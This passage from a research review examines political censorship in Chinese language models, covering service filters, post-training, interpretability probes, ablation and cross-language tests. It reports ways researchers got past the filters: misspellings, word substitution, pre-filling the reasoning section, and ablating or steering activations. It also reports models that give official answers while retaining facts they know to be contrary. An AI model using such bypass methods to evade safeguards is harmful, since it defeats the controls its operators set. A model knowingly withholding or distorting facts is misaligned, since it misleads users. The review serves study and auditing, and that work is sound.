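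Refusals are harder to explain by exposure to Chinese state media, because the GPT models were also trained on a good deal of it, yet they refused almost nothing in Chinese in Pan and Xu's tests. The slant in American models also seems smaller when researchers count specific claims. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 12% of its Chinese responses and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that several DeepSeek models taken together did so four times as often as American models. The American figures give a rough estimate of how often a model would repeat these talking points without the mandate, although Chinese developers may well use more state-influenced text.

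### Filters around the service

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters directly. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to the web versions of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked each question five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers, so they could see text that a service sent but did not leave on the screen.

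Some filters blocked a question before the model began to answer, some acted during or after a web search, and others withdrew what the model had written. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the server sent a complete reply naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones.

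Out of 240 questions, counting each language separately, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Blocks on incoming questions were very consistent, with four of the services blocking the same questions in all five attempts. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered one did so every time. This makes sense if the filter reacts to particular words, because a model words its answer differently each time.

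A withdrawn answer shows that the model wrote something its company would not display. Ablove and colleagues also got relevant answers to every blocked question by misspelling sensitive words or asking the model to replace them with others. The number of blocked questions is therefore a poor measure of what a company has trained into its model. The models may still have the mandated disposition, since a relevant answer can follow the official line.

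*R1dacted* reports a clearer contrast. When researchers ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, it gave only 13 clear refusals to 10,030 political prompts. The paper describes the same model as much stricter on Alibaba's own website. Someone who tested only the website would have attributed to the model caution that came mostly from the service.

### Isolating post-training

Even when a refusal comes from a model's weights, the mandate may not be the cause. Meta's Oversight Board, whose findings Osmonbekov also reports, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about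 Xi, once explaining that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests. Testing whether the mandate instilled a disposition therefore requires prompts that models outside the mandate will answer.

*R1dacted* used a new set of 10,030 prompts. The only suitable existing collection the researchers could find had 1,156 prompts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high suppressed about 83% of them because many asked for something harmful as well as political. To build the new set, the researchers derived 96 sensitive categories from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and been archived by the news organisation China Digital Times. GPT-4o then wrote 1,164 questions on these categories. The researchers also looked for clear English questions about China on the same subjects in two collections of Twitter and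 Reddit posts, each containing about 85 million posts.

The researchers then dropped any questions that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe. They put the rest to R1 and kept only those that it suppressed, meaning it skipped its usual written reasoning and either refused or gave a formulaic pro-government answer. R1 gave formulaic answers to 97.3% of the questions in the final set and refused the other 2.7%.

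R1's suppression rate on this set is therefore 100% by construction, and does not measure how often it suppresses political questions in general. A separate test gives a better estimate. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and did not select them by R1's response. R1 suppressed every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in another 20, which puts its overall rate above 87%. The lowest rate was two thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the famine of 1959 to 1961.

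The most useful comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1, so the two share their pretraining and differ in their later training. V3 gave formulaic answers to 12.92% of the 10,030 prompts and refused 0.48%, so it suppressed about 13% of the questions that R1 always suppressed. Choosing prompts by R1's behaviour exaggerates the gap somewhat, but R1's high suppression rate on new questions suggests that most of the gap is real.

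If pretraining text were the main cause, V3 should have behaved much more like R1. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 is the most likely explanation for the difference, although *R1dacted* cannot identify which examples or rewards produced it. A possible difference in hosting also weakens the comparison, because a host can affect how a model answers. The researchers ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure service but do not name the host they used for R1.

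Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for traces of post-training in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. They trained a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model learns to copy the suspect model's everyday processing, but not any special treatment of topics that those prompts don't cover. On those topics, the two models' activations should still differ.

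They measured the remaining difference by adding up one minus the cosine similarity of the two models' activations at each layer. The total is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on sensitive Chinese politics scored 5.0 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Similar prompts without the sensitive content scored slightly below that average. The Chinese political prompts did not stand out in the same comparison of Llama 2's base and post-trained versions.

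This suggests that Qwen's post-training gave it a distinct way of processing these topics, and that post-training in general does not. The signal is modest, however, compared with that from models with planted hidden behaviours, which scored between about 7 and 205 on the same measure. DeepSeek's older 7B model scored only 0.85.

Haselhorst and colleagues also stress that comparing a base model with its post-trained version cannot show that anyone installed the behaviour intentionally. They describe their test as this kind of comparison, but elsewhere write that the reference model for the censorship tests came from the same model family and was not a direct ancestor. Two related models may handle sensitive prompts differently for reasons unrelated to China. The Qwen result fits a post-training explanation, but it is weaker evidence for one than the contrast between R1 and V3.

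### Is the behaviour in R1's weights?

*R1dacted* presents R1 as the first known model to keep its political suppression when people run it themselves. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, June 2026) seems to contradict this. The audit put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight systems, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 on Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services hosts other companies' models. The answers from DeepSeek's service differed clearly from those of the other systems, but the answers from R1 on Bedrock did not.

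The audit measures how unusual a system's answers are, not whether they are correct. One test converts each answer into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then calculates its average distance from the other systems' answers to the same question. The other test compares an AI judge's ratings of how evasive or slanted each answer is. DeepSeek's service stood out in both tests on questions about China. Neither version of R1 stood out on 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, so the difference does not come from politics in general.

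The tests are unlikely to have missed the behaviour in the AWS version. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained copies of a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and from Claude. The more DeepSeek answers a mixture contained, the further the copy's answers moved from the rest, and the tests could detect a shift after a single pass through the data. If the AWS version had given formulaic answers at a rate close to that in *R1dacted*, the audit should have detected them.

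The choice of questions doesn't explain the conflict well either. The 10,030 prompts overstate R1's behaviour, but R1 also suppressed most of the new questions that GPT-4.1 wrote, which resemble the ones GPT-4o wrote for the audit.

Filters probably account for part of the difference between the two services. DeepSeek's website had them in 2025, and the audit found a similar split at Meta, whose own chatbot gave unusual answers about the company while the open-weight Llama 4 did not. The two services may also have run different versions of R1, but the audit does not specify which. This could matter because NIST calls R1-0528, a later version, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. However, neither filters nor version differences can explain why *R1dacted* found so much suppression in the published model.

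The way a host formats prompts might explain how both findings could be true. *R1dacted* reports that when researchers started R1's missing reasoning section with a few neutral words, the model gave full answers to almost 98% of the prompts it had previously suppressed. A host that automatically opened the reasoning section could have much the same effect on every user's question without changing the weights. Neither group tested this, so it remains a guess.

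On balance, the evidence suggests that the behaviour is in R1's weights. *R1dacted* reports that all its experiments used published models, which come without DeepSeek's filters. The American company Perplexity also retrained R1 on prompts covering about 300 censored topics, which would have made little sense if the suppression existed only on DeepSeek's website.

The AWS result still matters because it suggests that a disposition can be present in the weights but rarely appear in use. Researchers could settle the matter by running one copy of R1 on both sets of questions, with and without an opening for its reasoning. Until then, a suppression rate for R1 means little without the version, host and prompt format used to measure it.

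## What happens inside the model

Training a model to give official answers could have removed facts from it, changed which claims it treats as true, or changed only what it says. Pressing the model might get it to state facts about 1989 that it has been withholding, but not facts it has lost.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for withheld facts in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (32 billion and 8 billion parameters). They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The larger model answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They collected claims from GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the same questions,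 kept those that recurred in at least three of 20 answers, and had a Google model check them, which gave more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about symbols of the 1989 protests, the facts mention candles and the image of "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks.

The larger model contradicted at least one reference fact in 36.6% of its answers and refused 6.4% of the time. The smaller one contradicted at least one in 45.4% and refused 17.6% of the time. The rates of false answers are high partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. They scored a refusal at 50 out of 100 and a false answer close to zero, so they mostly kept questions that drew false answers.

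The same models also got many of the facts right. Over ten answers to each question, the larger model stated 68.8% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. The smaller model did so for 26.5% of the facts, and for 73.2% after training on general honesty examples unrelated to China. Those examples could not have taught it the facts, so it must have already known them. But the questions deliberately covered the best-known aspects of each topic, and a model may well know less about obscure events.

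The researchers then showed each model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false answers. Guessing would score 50%. The larger model scored 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same answers. The smaller model scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, mainly because the smaller model marked 29% of the true answers as false. The test left out answers on which the measures of honesty disagreed, so the models judged only the clearer cases.

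The models did worse when asked directly whether their last answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The larger one scored 75.3% and the smaller one 34.4%, which is worse than guessing. The smaller model reported problems in 20.5% of its false answers and 51.6% of its true ones. It apparently applied different standards to a text depending on whether the text was presented as its own.

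Training did not remove the models' knowledge of most of these facts, since they could still produce the correct facts themselves. Their performance as judges would not show this on its own, because a model could judge well without recalling any facts, by treating official phrasing as a sign of unreliability.

### Reasoning and answers

Researchers can also look for withheld information in the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics taken from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Twelve requests produced an error or a blank reply. For all the others, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic, but in 72 cases, about 11%, the final answer contained none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 wildfires in Maui and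 internet censorship in Iran.

An answer with none of the keywords has probably dropped the subject, but counting keywords doesn't show which facts it left out. To find out, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have written. R1's actual answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "fact", and they used "innovation" and "enhance", both common in the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, more often than V3's responses did.

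This comparison is weak because V3 received the reasoning without the original question. It may sometimes have reviewed the reasoning as writing, which would explain why "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" are also high on the list of missing words. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own API, so filters may have affected some answers.

A model's written reasoning is not always franker than its answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek's R1 on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and R1 failed all ten in both Chinese and English. Its reasoning stated that Taiwan "has been an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times" and that the model had to convey the One China principle accurately. This is less surprising because DeepSeek's safety training graded the reasoning as well as the answer (Cyberey and Evans, *Steering the CensorShip*,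 2025).

Cyberey and Evans tested three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, but on only 2% to 5% of harmful ones, such as requests for help with a crime. Almost every political refusal came without reasoning. On another 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, the models skipped the reasoning and answered anyway, often in terms close to the government's. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression". Because the models often write no reasoning before an official answer, researchers have to examine their internal activations.

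### Directions and probes

At each layer, a model's activations for a token are a list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B). Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions along which a concept or behaviour varies.

Suppose a model used only two numbers. Prompts on censored topics have average activations of (7, 9), and comparison prompts average (1, 1). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so dividing by 10 gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a new prompt with activations h = (10, 5). To find how far it lies along the direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

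h · v = 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10.

Ablation removes this part of the activations by subtracting it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v = (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3).

The new position along v is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so later parts of the model cannot use information from that direction. The position along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 5. If the model's answers change, the direction helped produce the original ones. A correlation between the direction and the answers could not establish this.

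Ablation can also damage other information. In the example, the first number fell from 10 to 4. If later layers used that number to identify which event the prompt was about, the model might discuss a different event.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. Frank trained probes to distinguish 24 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics from 24 comparison prompts, and they were 100% accurate at every layer tested in all nine models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because probes that distinguished food from technology also reached 100%, as did probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels.

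A perfect score was almost guaranteed because Frank had 48 points in thousands of dimensions. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points into any two groups, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. With four points this can fail, for example when opposite corners of a square belong to the same group. In general, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate any grouping of up to d + 1 points, unless the points line up in special ways.

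Testing a probe on a topic absent from its training is much more informative. Frank trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, and at the best layer they scored on average between 93.8% and 100% in eight models. With shuffled labels, probes scored about 50% in a similar test. The models therefore represent something that questions about Tibet, Xinjiang and Tiananmen have in common. However, the comparison prompts avoided topics concerning the Communist Party, so a probe might do equally well by recognising Chinese politics in general rather than political sensitivity.

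Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates some models' scores. Zhipu's GLM-4 scored 94.8% at its best layer but averaged 78.8% across a band of layers that Frank fixed in advance. Phi-4-mini, which is outside the mandate, scored 99.0% at its best layer, so a model can evidently recognise these topics without being trained in how the Chinese state wants it to treat them.

### From recognising a topic to answering

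In Frank's account, the model detects a topic, selects a policy for it, and produces an answer that follows the policy. Frank calls the second stage routing and argues that post-training mostly changes this stage while leaving knowledge in place. The three stages describe what the experiments found and do not correspond to three separate parts of the model.

The main evidence for separating detection from policy comes from models that recognise the same topics but treat them differently. Frank presents Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, as the clearest case. Probes detected sensitive topics in its activations, yet it refused no political prompts in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank concludes that its developer never trained it to act on what it detects.

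The evidence for Yi is limited because Frank's tables include no score for it on held-out topics and no rating for official framing, and Frank argues that counting refusals misses most political control. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5-7B are a better example. Probes did well on held-out topics in both models, at least at the best layer, yet Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers were mostly propaganda and GLM-4's were not.

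This contrast makes it unlikely that recognition alone produces the official answers. To find out whether the direction a probe detects influences these answers, Frank had to remove that direction.

### What ablation changed

Frank removed the political direction from four models and concludes that three of them (GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and a small DeepSeek model trained on R1's outputs) then answered accurately. The paper's abstract describes this as eliminating censorship in most of the models tested.

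The tables offer much less support. Human reviewers rated 15 of the three models' 32 answers (46.9%) accurate before the ablation and 17 of 32 (53.1%) after it. Evasions in line with the official position fell from six to four, and partly factual answers rose from five to seven. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. The models also had little censorship to remove, since only six of the original answers were evasive and Phi-4-mini was never under the mandate.

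Refusals in Qwen3-8B changed more, at least on one topic. When Frank derived the direction from Tiananmen prompts alone, removing it cut refusals of such prompts from about 100% to zero. Removing a sentiment, formality or random direction changed the model's overall refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, so the effect probably doesn't come just from disturbing the activations. But removing a direction derived from eight topics lowered refusals across 72 prompts only from 23.6% to roughly 18.4%. Frank describes this as a drop of about four points, though the two rates differ by about five. The Tiananmen direction does not seem to control political refusals in general.

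The Tiananmen experiment also has a design weakness, because four of the eight prompts Frank used to set the strength of the intervention also appeared in the test. Frank repeated the experiment with separate prompts, found almost no refusals after the ablation, and considers the problem resolved. But the model had refused none of the ten new test prompts before the ablation, so the repeated experiment could not show that the ablation removes refusals.

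Removing the political direction also made Qwen3-8B get history wrong. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when the Party invited criticism. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were incoherent, and 1% were accurate. Frank reports a confabulation rate of 72%, which apparently also includes generic answers that drifted off topic.

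Frank's explanation is that the direction in this model carries information about the event as well as the signal to censor it, like the first number in the two-dimensional example. The strength of the intervention may also have contributed. In the example, ablation subtracts exactly the part of h that lies along v, but Frank subtracted between two and 20 times that part. Even subtracting twice that part would turn a position of 10 along v into −10 instead of zero, which is closer to pushing the model in the opposite direction than to removing something. Frank found that the answers lost coherence at the highest strength.

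One comparison favours Frank's explanation. When a different direction, associated with refusing harmful requests, was removed from the same model, it described no wrong events. But it still refused 35% of the prompts and evaded 23%, and none of its answers were fully accurate. Casademunt and colleagues recovered many facts from other Qwen3 models, so Qwen3-8B's confused answers are weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Still, those answers make it risky to assume that removing a model's refusals will leave it truthful.

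Frank also asked whether political censorship uses the same direction as the refusal of harmful requests. In four of five models, including Qwen3-8B, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Most unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this does not rule out a connection later in the model's processing. In GLM-4, the two directions nearly coincided in the early layers when measured with one set of political prompts, but were much less aligned with a broader set. Political directions also did not carry over between models. Applying Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4 changed the number of refusals only from five to four out of 48. Each developer's training appears to organize censorship differently inside the model, even where the resulting answers are similar.

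*How Alignment Routes*, a follow-up by Frank (2026), is more cautious and traces refusal to smaller parts of the model. Qwen3-8B refused only nine of 120 sensitive prompts, and eight of the nine concerned Tiananmen. The experiments focused on attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

One attention head in the middle of the model concentrated on the sensitive words in a prompt. Frank replaced its activations with those it had produced on a matched harmless prompt, then measured how likely the model was to give the harmless prompt's answer. The replacement closed only about 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts, but the measure Frank used to identify the head never reached as high a value in 10,000 random comparisons. Disabling the head also weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested for a contribution to refusal.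 The head seems to help start a process that many other parts of the model carry out.

The result was similar for Phi-4-mini's refusals of harmful requests, but the change in behaviour was larger. Disabling the attention head most important to these refusals left 32 of 33 in place, while disabling ten heads across several layers left only eight. A behaviour can therefore be spread across a model's components and still depend on a small fraction of them.

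### Features for the official position

Frank looked for directions that matched known sensitive topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, started with the differences between two models. A crosscoder is a small network trained to represent both models' activations using the same large dictionary of features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and only a few features are active at a time. They reserved part of the dictionary for features that could help represent only one model's activations.

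Researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 100 million matched stretches of ordinary web text and chat. Among the features reserved for Qwen was one for alignment with the Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced something close to propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature, and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Across 30 prompts, an AI judge rated Qwen's answers as more favourable to the Party when the feature was strengthened and less favourable when it was weakened. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama.

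This result suggests that refusal and reframing can depend on the same internal feature, since changing its strength made one model replace a refusal with propaganda or with a more factual answer. The feature also affected many topics, unlike Frank's Tiananmen direction. When the researchers strengthened it on prompts about other countries, Qwen began to write about the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature was not a general tendency towards propaganda.

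The broad feature appeared in all three of the researchers' crosscoder training runs. Narrower features, for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the argument over Chinese "debt traps", appeared in only two. The researchers also found a similar broad feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is not a fully independent replication.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features found in only one model had no meaningful connection with that model's behaviour. Earlier work had led them to expect political features, and they make no claim about whether such features come from deliberate training or from the text a model learned from. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. A model can evidently develop a feature for a country's favoured narrative without a legal mandate.

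Cyberey and Evans derived a direction for thought suppression by comparing activations on prompts where the model was likely to skip its reasoning with those where it was likely to start reasoning. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction made the 7-billion-parameter model reason about prompts it had refused. It then gave several reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject, including government censorship. The researchers changed only the activations and put no facts about Tiananmen into the prompt, so the information must have come from the model.

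The model's answers about Taiwan are harder to interpret. As the intervention grew stronger, the model went from affirming the One China principle to acknowledging that the matter is complex, and finally to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. All three answers came from the same weights, and there is no obvious reason to treat the last as the model's hidden opinion. Researchers can check whether an intervention brings out the correct answer to a factual question, but on a contested political question they can only observe that it changed the answer. These are also selected examples, with no measure of how often the method works.

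### What retained knowledge implies for depth

A model can retain facts and still treat false claims as true in some contexts, so recovering the facts does not fully settle whether training changed its beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues wrote false claims into a model's instructions, its internal representations of those claims remained distinct from its representations of true ones. When they instead trained the model on many synthetic documents, the representations often came to resemble those of genuine knowledge, although claims that contradicted basic facts about the world stayed distinguishable.

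The official claims of the two Qwen3 models look more like the first case. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of identical statements, in which one followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe then separated the models' true political answers from false ones with a balanced accuracy of 71.3% for the larger model and 82.7% for the smaller, though it wrongly flagged 43% of the larger model's true answers. The models' activations therefore distinguish true from false political answers to some extent, even though the probe's training data contained nothing about censorship.

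*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on instructions. Models told not to mention certain concepts avoided the words, but the concepts remained easy to recover from their activations and still influenced what they wrote. Instructions, unlike post-training, leave the weights unchanged, so this is only a parallel.

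Pretraining on official text could have a deeper effect, because it resembles the document training that Slocum and colleagues used. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on scripted Chinese news, they may have changed what it represented as true as well as what it output. A Chinese model could contain accurate information about Tiananmen that it leaves out of its answers, yet represent the official account of a less familiar event as true. The evidence that post-training mainly affects what a model outputs is therefore strongest for famous events with many independent accounts.

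The Interim Measures do not require a model to believe that the official account is true. If they did, retained knowledge to the contrary would be good evidence that the mandated disposition is shallow. But a model can comply with the Measures while retaining the prohibited facts, just as a doctor who keeps a patient's diagnosis secret still knows it and may be deeply committed to confidentiality. Knowing the diagnosis even helps the doctor recognise an indirect question whose answer would reveal it.

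The self-classification results are stronger evidence of shallowness than the retained facts. A model committed to defending the official account should also defend it when judging someone else's text. The two Qwen3 models usually marked their own official claims as false when the claims appeared to come from another model. Their training seems to have changed how they answer political questions without giving them a general commitment to the claims in those answers. For the facts the models retain, a developer who wants accurate answers needs to change only how they answer, without having to reteach the history.

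## Changes with language and script

If a model held national unity as a general value, it would defend the official position as readily in Korean as in Chinese. A learned response to surface cues should weaken as a question's wording differs more from the training examples, and it might disappear in a language those examples never used.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the mainland public, so a model could follow a consistent rule of giving the official account to mainland readers and a factual one to everyone else. Its answers would then change with the language even though it was following the same rule throughout. Interpreting such a change therefore requires knowing its cause.

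### R1 in four languages

*R1dacted* tested DeepSeek's R1 in Korean and Farsi as well as Chinese and English. GPT-4o translated all 10,030 of the paper's English prompts into the other three languages, and GPT-4.1 judged whether R1 refused each prompt or gave a formulaic pro-government answer. R1 did one or the other for 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

The English figure is 100% because the researchers kept only the prompts that R1 suppressed in English. This selection can create an apparent gap between languages where none exists. Suppose that, in every language, R1 always suppresses half of the candidate prompts and suppresses each of the others half the time. Selecting prompts with a single English run would keep all of the first group and about half of the second, so about a third of the selected prompts would be ones that R1 suppresses only half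 the time. A second run, in English or any other language, would then show about 83% suppression. Korean's 81.3% therefore doesn't establish that R1's suppression rate is 19 points lower in Korean than in English.

Comparisons among the three translated figures are safer, since the researchers did not use any of them to select prompts. R1 suppressed far more in Chinese than in Korean, and more in Korean than in Farsi. *R1dacted* suggests that this may reflect how much weight each language had in DeepSeek's training, but does not test this. Poor translations or R1's weaker Farsi might also explain some of the drop.

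Even the 61% rate in Farsi is high, since DeepSeek had little reason to include that language in its political training. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's pretraining, suppressed about 13% of the same prompts in English. If R1's suppression depended on particular Chinese or English words, it should have mostly disappeared in Farsi, although names such as Xi Jinping remain recognisable in translation. R1's training seems to have taught it something about the subjects themselves that carried over to other languages, though less reliably the more those languages differed from the ones used in training.

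R1 refused 2.7% of the prompts outright in English, or about 270, but only about two in Chinese, about five in Farsi and none in Korean. Since it suppressed nearly everything in Chinese, it must have given official answers in that language to most of the prompts it refused in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make R1 look less censored in Chinese than in English.

### Models that answer in English but not in Chinese

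GLM-Z1, a Zhipu model, behaves very differently from R1. It answered all 32 of Frank's English questions accurately, but refused three or four of the 16 Chinese ones and reframed others. The Chinese set contained only the two most hostile of the four levels of wording, so the fair comparison is with the 16 English questions at those levels. With so few questions, the refusals could all fall on the Chinese side by chance. If language made no difference, this would happen about 11% of the time with three refusals and about 5% of the time with four.

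Comparing several models gives stronger evidence for the pattern. Six of the eight models Frank compared refused nothing in English. Two of these six, both from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, refused nothing in Chinese either. The other four (GLM-Z1, GLM-4, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and a small DeepSeek model trained on R1's outputs) each refused between two and four of the 16 Chinese questions. The results are not independent, because the models received the same questions, but they make it unlikely that the extra refusals are due to chance.

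Frank argues that Phi-4-mini, which is not subject to the mandate, refuses only provocatively worded questions, while the Chinese models refuse certain topics even when the question is neutral. The Chinese-language set had no neutral questions, so it could not show whether this difference holds in Chinese.

The models differ more clearly in the content of their answers. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and found propaganda in 78% of the DeepSeek model's answers and 9% of Phi-4-mini's. Another 59% of Phi-4-mini's answers were evasive. Both models were less forthcoming in Chinese, but only the DeepSeek model regularly replaced the facts with the official account.

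### One language in two scripts

Comparing a model's answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese is much more controlled than comparing its answers in Chinese and English. Chinese and English differ in grammar, vocabulary and readership, and translations are never exact, but software can convert a question from one Chinese script to the other without changing a word. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones.

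Ahmed and colleagues compared responses in Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters from seven OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta models, none of which had to meet the Chinese mandate. They asked each model to "tell me about" 582 keywords that Chinese platforms had censored, 500 people from a database of political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, repeating each prompt ten times in each script. When asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT described their language, religion and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

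The overall results are more mixed than this example. The classifier the team trained to recognise censored text flagged Simplified answers significantly more often than Traditional ones for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. For the two Claude models, it flagged almost no Simplified answers but a substantial share of Traditional ones. The models also refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times, against 7,850), although one would expect censored training text to lead to more refusals in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of that difference, and sexual keywords drew more refusals than any other category.

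The team also asked about 491 neutral nouns to check whether answers differed between scripts even on uncensored subjects. Llama's answers differed on these nouns too, so its result may have little to do with censorship. GPT-4o and the Gemini models passed this check on the classifier. Ahmed and colleagues did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran, and they acknowledge that cultural differences between the regions could contribute to the results.

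### Taiwan's status in each script

Studies of Taiwan's sovereignty have found much larger script effects. In October 2026, Ko gave models pairs of opposing statements, one consistent with Taiwan's self-government and one stating Beijing's position, and asked whether each was true. The score for a pair is the probability of "yes" to the first statement minus the probability of "yes" to the second:

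d = P(yes | Taiwanese position) − P(yes | Beijing's position).

Scores range from +1, for a model that always affirms the Taiwanese position and rejects Beijing's, to −1, for one that does the reverse. Averaged over 16 pairs of statements, NVIDIA's Bolt scored +0.58 in Traditional characters, +0.57 in English and +0.05 in Simplified characters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored −0.07 in Traditional, −0.15 in English and −0.36 in Simplified. On similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, both models scored above +0.9 in English and both scripts, and the scripts differed by at most 0.02, so the gap on Taiwan is not simply due to the models reading Simplified Chinese less well. On three pairs about the 1989 protests, the gap between scripts was only 0.10 to 0.13.

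The American model's answers vary more between languages and scripts, while the Chinese model, Qwen, keeps its mandated lean towards Beijing in all those tested. Asked four open questions about the status of "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the official name that Taiwan's government uses, Qwen called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time, including all 12 times in English. It also refused all nine English requests about 1989 and seven of nine in each Chinese script.

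Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In Simplified characters, Bolt affirmed that "Taiwan" is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91, but this fell to 0.23 when Ko used the name "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". Anyone with a settled view of the island's status would treat the two claims alike. Ko suggests that the longer name may not match a formula the model learned from mainland text, or that it may signal that the writer is Taiwanese.

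Ko cites other tests with similar results. In *Same statement, different script* (2026), Hsiao found that converting a statement about Taiwan from Traditional to Simplified characters moved commercial models towards Beijing's position. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed all ten basic questions of the Taiwan Sovereignty Benchmark in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified, according to the benchmark's developers.

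These results change how one should read *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, an earlier benchmark from February 2026. It put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in English and Chinese and reports that 15 behaved differently in the two languages, although its results table shows a difference for only 12. Three Chinese models did worse in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, Qwen 2.5 passed three in Chinese and two in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. The paper suggests that developers may have tuned the English answers as propaganda for foreigners, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

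Only DeepSeek's difference reached statistical significance in the paper's test (p = 0.046), which relies on an approximation that is unreliable with so few questions. Four questions changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. An exact test puts the probability of a split that lopsided at one in eight, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. Another explanation, simpler than propaganda, is that all the Chinese questions were in Traditional characters, which may have drawn more Taiwanese answers than English did. Simplified Chinese might have produced the lowest scores.

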